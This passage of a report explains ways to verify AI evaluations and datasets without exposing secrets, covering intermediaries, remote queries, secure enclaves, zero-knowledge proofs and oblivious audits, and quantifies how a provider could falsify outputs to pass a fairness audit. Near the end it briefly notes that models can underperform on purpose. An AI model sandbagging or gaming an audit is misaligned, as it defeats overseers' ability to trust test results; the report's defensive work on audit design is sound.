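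The provider can also challenge the people who run the test. Outside experts must declare their interests, and the Commission has to consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator with an arrangement like Epoch's would have to explain it. Under Article 101, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

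### Making a secret test fairer

Reviewers with security clearance can check dangerous test items without making them public. They could work in an enclave, a controlled system that they can't copy data from. If they disagree with the regulator, a neutral examiner can decide, much like a third person brought in when two graders disagree about a score. The examiner should see all the failures and a random selection of the passes, and should have the power to change the score, because an examiner who can only comment protects the developer much less.

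For less dangerous tests, the evaluator can retire and publish some items every year. If it draws 80 of its 400 items at random and outsiders find no defects in them, the defect rate in the full test is probably below 4%. If the evaluator made a commitment to the items before the test, readers can also confirm that it did not change them afterwards. The evaluator has to replace the retired items with 80 equally hard ones, or scores from different years won't be comparable. Publication also comes too late to help a developer that has already lost months of sales.

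A regulator can sometimes avoid relying on secret items. Once a secret test has revealed a weakness, the regulator can write new requests of the same kind and give them to the developer with the model's replies. If the model complies with 3% of such requests, 100 new ones have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure, which the developer can examine and try to reproduce. One failure is enough to show a violation if the rule forbids any working instructions for a weapon, but the regulator will need a much larger set if the rule allows failures on up to 2% of requests.

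## Checking data without reading it

A checker can learn a fact about a whole dataset without reading it if someone or something else examines the data and reports only the result. The examiner could be a person both sides trust, the holder's computer running the checker's program, or a sealed chip. The holder can also compute the result alone and supply a mathematical proof that it did so correctly. These methods reveal very little of the data, but the claims they support are narrower than they may seem.

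### A trusted intermediary

The simplest arrangement uses a neutral person or organisation:

1. The developer and the regulator agree on the questions, such as how many of the 10,000 scores are wrong, and on the form of the answers.
2. The developer gives the intermediary access to every item.
3. The intermediary examines the items and works out the answers.
4. It reports those answers to both sides and nothing else.

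If a human intermediary checks the data, the regulator gets a statement such as "the intermediary reports that 120 of the 10,000 items it received have wrong scores". This is testimony, and it covers only the items that the developer handed over. But a person can answer questions that software answers poorly, such as whether a reply would help someone make a nerve agent.

The agreed questions may turn out to be too narrow. Suppose the parties ask only about wrong scores, and the intermediary notices that 2,000 of the requests are rewordings of others. If the intermediary may only answer the agreed questions, it can't tell the regulator about the rewordings. The agreement should therefore let it add a warning when those answers alone would mislead.

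Bucknall and colleagues note that using an intermediary requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation. Both sides also have to find someone trustworthy and unbiased. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think this would be extremely difficult between rival states and propose using tamper-proof hardware instead.

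### Remote queries

In a remote query, the checker sends a program to the data. The nonprofit OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, tried it with the AI research group EleutherAI on a non-public training dataset of more than 200,000 documents. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the steps:

1. The evaluator studied mock data, which had the same structure as the real data but invented contents.
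2. It wrote a search program and tested it on the mock data.
3. It sent the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. EleutherAI ran the approved program on the real data.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary, without the documents.

The evaluator wanted to know whether the dataset contained information about three biological agents, fairly harmless stand-ins for more dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza and the respiratory virus RSV. The UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied some documents containing plenty of material on all three, so the project could measure how well the search worked. For "subtilis", the program found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of its hits were relevant. For "influenza", it found only 57%, and about four in five hits were irrelevant. The results for "RSV" were similar.

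With an unfamiliar dataset, neither side would have known that the influenza search missed more than two in five documents. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well their program performs before they run it on hidden data.

The method should work well on evaluation data when the question can be answered by counting. A regulator could have the developer search all 10,000 requests for rewordings of one another, which a small random sample rarely reveals. The developer would need to make sure queries that look harmless individually don't expose an item when combined. If one query counts the failures among all 10,000 transcripts and another counts them among the first 9,999, the difference shows whether the model failed on the last one.

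Remote queries work less well when the checker has secrets of its own, because the holder has to read and approve the program. An evaluator that searched a developer's training data for its 400 secret requests would reveal them to the developer. It could send hashes instead, but these would match only exact copies.

After a remote query, the evaluator has only the holder's assurance that the approved program returned the reported number on the promised data, though this is more specific than the assurance the holder might otherwise give. In the EleutherAI project, the evaluator could not verify that the program had run as specified or on the right dataset, and OpenMined left this problem to future work.

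### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave makes this assurance much harder to fake. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read the data inside. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a hash of the software it is running. Anyone can check that this signed record, called an attestation, came from a genuine chip.

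Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this idea:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and the test items.
2. The enclave starts up and produces an attestation, which the auditor and the developer compare with the software they expect.
3. The auditor encrypts the test and the developer encrypts the model, so that only the enclave can open them.
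4. The enclave runs the test and calculates one overall score.
5. It signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the program and the items, and publishes the record in a public log.

The record supports the statement "a genuine chip ran the program with this hash on the model and items with these hashes, and the score was R". If the developer also serves its model from enclaves, customers can get an attestation that each reply comes from the audited model.

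The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's cloud using an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. It ran without the graphics processors (GPUs) that usually run such models. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an ordinary GPU, and took about 110 times as long. If 10,000 replies average 500 tokens each, one such machine would need about a month and cost $290, while the GPU would need seven hours and cost $6. Many developers would object to waiting a month, though few would mind the extra $284.

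Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it in memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. A customer who uses the full model would therefore have a signed result for a weaker one. The researchers expected enclaves with GPUs to remove the need for compression in a model of this size and to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times.

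Government institutes have taken part in several trials with GPU enclaves. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 pilot by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. It took 28 minutes, of which transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds. The participants spent the rest writing and approving the program, even though they were all on the same call.

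In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model from a leading developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The evaluation institute AVERI used unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. The computing overhead should be below 5%, though this figure comes from earlier measurements of the hardware. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement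 between OpenMined and CAISI, a US government AI centre.

Sometimes the program itself contains secrets, such as how the developer runs its model. The software in the Gemini trials is designed to let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the enclave restricts those parts to approved basic operations that cannot send data out. The other side can then rule out a leak without learning what the hidden code does.

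The system's security depends on who controls the hardware. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break it. But in the Gemini trials, Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, so the evaluators depended on the chip manufacturers and on the absence of serious flaws. Researchers have found several ways to attack such chips. Running the test on chips from different manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, but Schnabl and colleagues note that one broken chip would be enough to leak the model or the test.

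### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on committed data gave a stated result, and reveals nothing else about the data. The checker doesn't have to trust a chip, only the cryptography. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer gives the regulator a commitment to the data.
2. They agree on a program, such as one that counts the items labelled "correct".
3. The developer runs the program and translates each step into equations that hold only if it did the step correctly.
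4. It uses cryptography to compress these equations into a short proof that they all hold.
5. The regulator checks the proof against the commitment and the stated result.

The proof supports the claim that the developer has data matching the commitment and that the agreed program gives the stated result on them. A dishonest developer has a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false result.

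Proving that a language model produced a particular output takes much more computation than counting labels. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for one run of a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and 2.4 seconds to check it. If each of 10,000 requests needed one such proof, the developer would need about 45 days to produce them on the same hardware, and the regulator could check them all in under seven hours. Leading commercial models are probably much larger, so their proofs would take longer.

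The paper proposes a lighter method, in which the developer commits to the whole calculation and then opens one path through it. Committing takes about six milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But opening the path reveals the weights along it, so a developer would have to accept a small leak to gain this speed.

Researchers are also working on proofs about training, which could help establish a dataset's history. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but it estimates proving times by timing separate operations on artificial data and adding up the results. *ZKPROV* (2025) describes a proof that a response came from a model trained on an authorised dataset, and reports that producing and checking one takes less than a second for up to 32 layers of a model. Such a proof is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a model learned from approved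 medical data, but less useful for ruling out contamination, because the model may also have learned from the test questions.

### A proof that 97% of the items are "correct"

Suppose a developer gives a model an exam with 10,000 questions. It stores each question with the model's answer and a label, "correct" or "incorrect", and sends the regulator the fingerprint of the whole set. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof that 97% of the items behind this fingerprint carry the label "correct". If the proof is valid, the regulator knows that:

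- the developer had 10,000 items that match the fingerprint when it made the proof
- exactly 9,700 of them carry the label "correct".

This count has no margin of error, unlike an estimate from a sample. But the proof leaves some important facts open:

- Whether the labels are right. The developer could label 9,700 of 10,000 blank files "correct" and produce an equally valid proof.
- Whether the fingerprint covers every item. If the developer first removed 300 wrong answers, the true score is 94.2%.
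- Whether this dataset was the one used. The developer may have calculated its published score from other questions, or tested a different model.

A more ambitious proof could close some of these gaps by having the program run a committed model on each question and compare the answer with a committed key. This would rule out the blank files. The regulator would still have to check that the key is right and that the committed model is the one on sale. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps between the assumptions behind such certificates and the way audits work in practice.

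### Oblivious audits

A company that knows which items a regulator will check can fix those and ignore the rest. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the searches that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, then run the same searches itself and deleted what it found. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite this case as a reason to hide the sample from the company. Their proposal, from August 2026, has four steps:

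1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, such as 13,500 bank customers.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and commits to the outputs.
3. The auditor retrieves the outputs for a uniformly random subset, and the provider doesn't learn which ones it took.
4. The auditor uses them to decide whether the model passes.

For the third step, the auditor uses private information retrieval. It sends an encrypted list with a one at the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The provider combines this list with its database without decrypting the list, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. With a 128 KiB database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no outputs, each retrieval takes about a millisecond.

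The paper uses the method to test whether a model treats two groups of people equally. Let d be the gap between the groups' approval rates and ε the largest gap allowed. If the provider knows the audit set, it has to falsify at least

(d − ε) × n

outputs to pass, where n is the size of the smaller group in that set. To hide a gap one percentage point over the limit with 200 people in each group, two false outputs are enough.

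If the provider knows only the candidate set, it can't tell which outputs to falsify. The main theorem states that it will pass with a probability of at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

outputs, where N is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. This number is higher because N is larger than n and because the provider needs a safety margin, the square root, in case of an unlucky draw. Godinot and colleagues say the protocol forces the provider to make this many changes. But they prove only that this many are sufficient, so fewer might also work.

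To catch the falsified outputs, the auditor includes some people for whom it already knows the model's genuine output, for example because it used the public service as an ordinary customer. The researchers used three datasets to calculate the chance of catching a provider that wants to hide half of its gap. The table shows some of the results with 50 known cases.

| Dataset and grouping | False outputs if the provider knows the audit set | False outputs if it doesn't | Chance of detection if it knows | Chance of detection if it doesn't |
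| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Reoffending, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set helps, but probably less than these figures suggest. In all seven combinations studied, the safety margin is larger than the allowed gap, so the formula requires a gap below zero. The researchers instead assumed that the provider would remove the gap entirely. In the credit card example, an ordinary statistical calculation suggests that about 120 false outputs would already give the provider an 80% chance of passing, the target the researchers set for it. The chance of detection would then be about 30%, which is still better than 20%.

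The method also assumes that the candidate set represents the people the model deals with, and that the provider can't easily recognise the known cases. It works poorly when one group is very small, as in the hate speech data. It doesn't keep a test secret either, because a developer that receives 10,000 candidate requests could train its model on all of them.

A hash tree and a late random draw would also stop the provider from tailoring its outputs to the sample. With private retrieval, though, the provider doesn't learn the sample even afterwards, so the auditor can reuse the same known cases.

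### What still needs a person's judgement

An enclave or a proof can guarantee that a program followed its instructions, but someone still has to decide whether the instructions were right, including how to score partial answers. This is also true when the grader is an AI model. If the grader flags 100 of 10,000 replies as dangerous but misses another 100, a valid proof will certify a failure rate of 1% when the true rate is 2%. To discover the error, an expert has to read some of the replies that the grader passed.

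Something similar happened in the EleutherAI project. A closer look showed that many of the documents the search had missed were about products and laboratory reagents, but the evaluator could not have learned this from the summary. OpenMined suggested that in such cases the developer might release a few documents for the evaluator to read.

People also have to judge what a correct result means. A chemist may think the test omits an important class of weapon, and a model may behave differently outside the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is "very difficult" to make sure that results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Models can also underperform on purpose. Petrie and colleagues say that making evaluations robust to models trained to do this is a very difficult open problem, even with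 secure hardware.

An intermediary can make such judgements, but the checker then has to trust those judgements without seeing the evidence. Remote queries, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs protect the data by preventing outsiders from reading it, including the people most likely to notice that the question was badly chosen.

The parties can reduce this problem by combining a proof with a small random sample. In the exam example, the regulator could have a cleared expert read 299 of the 10,000 items, chosen after the developer made the fingerprint. If all 299 labels are right, the share of wrong labels is probably below 1%, so the model's true score on these items is between 96% and 98%. At ten minutes per item, the expert would need about 50 hours.
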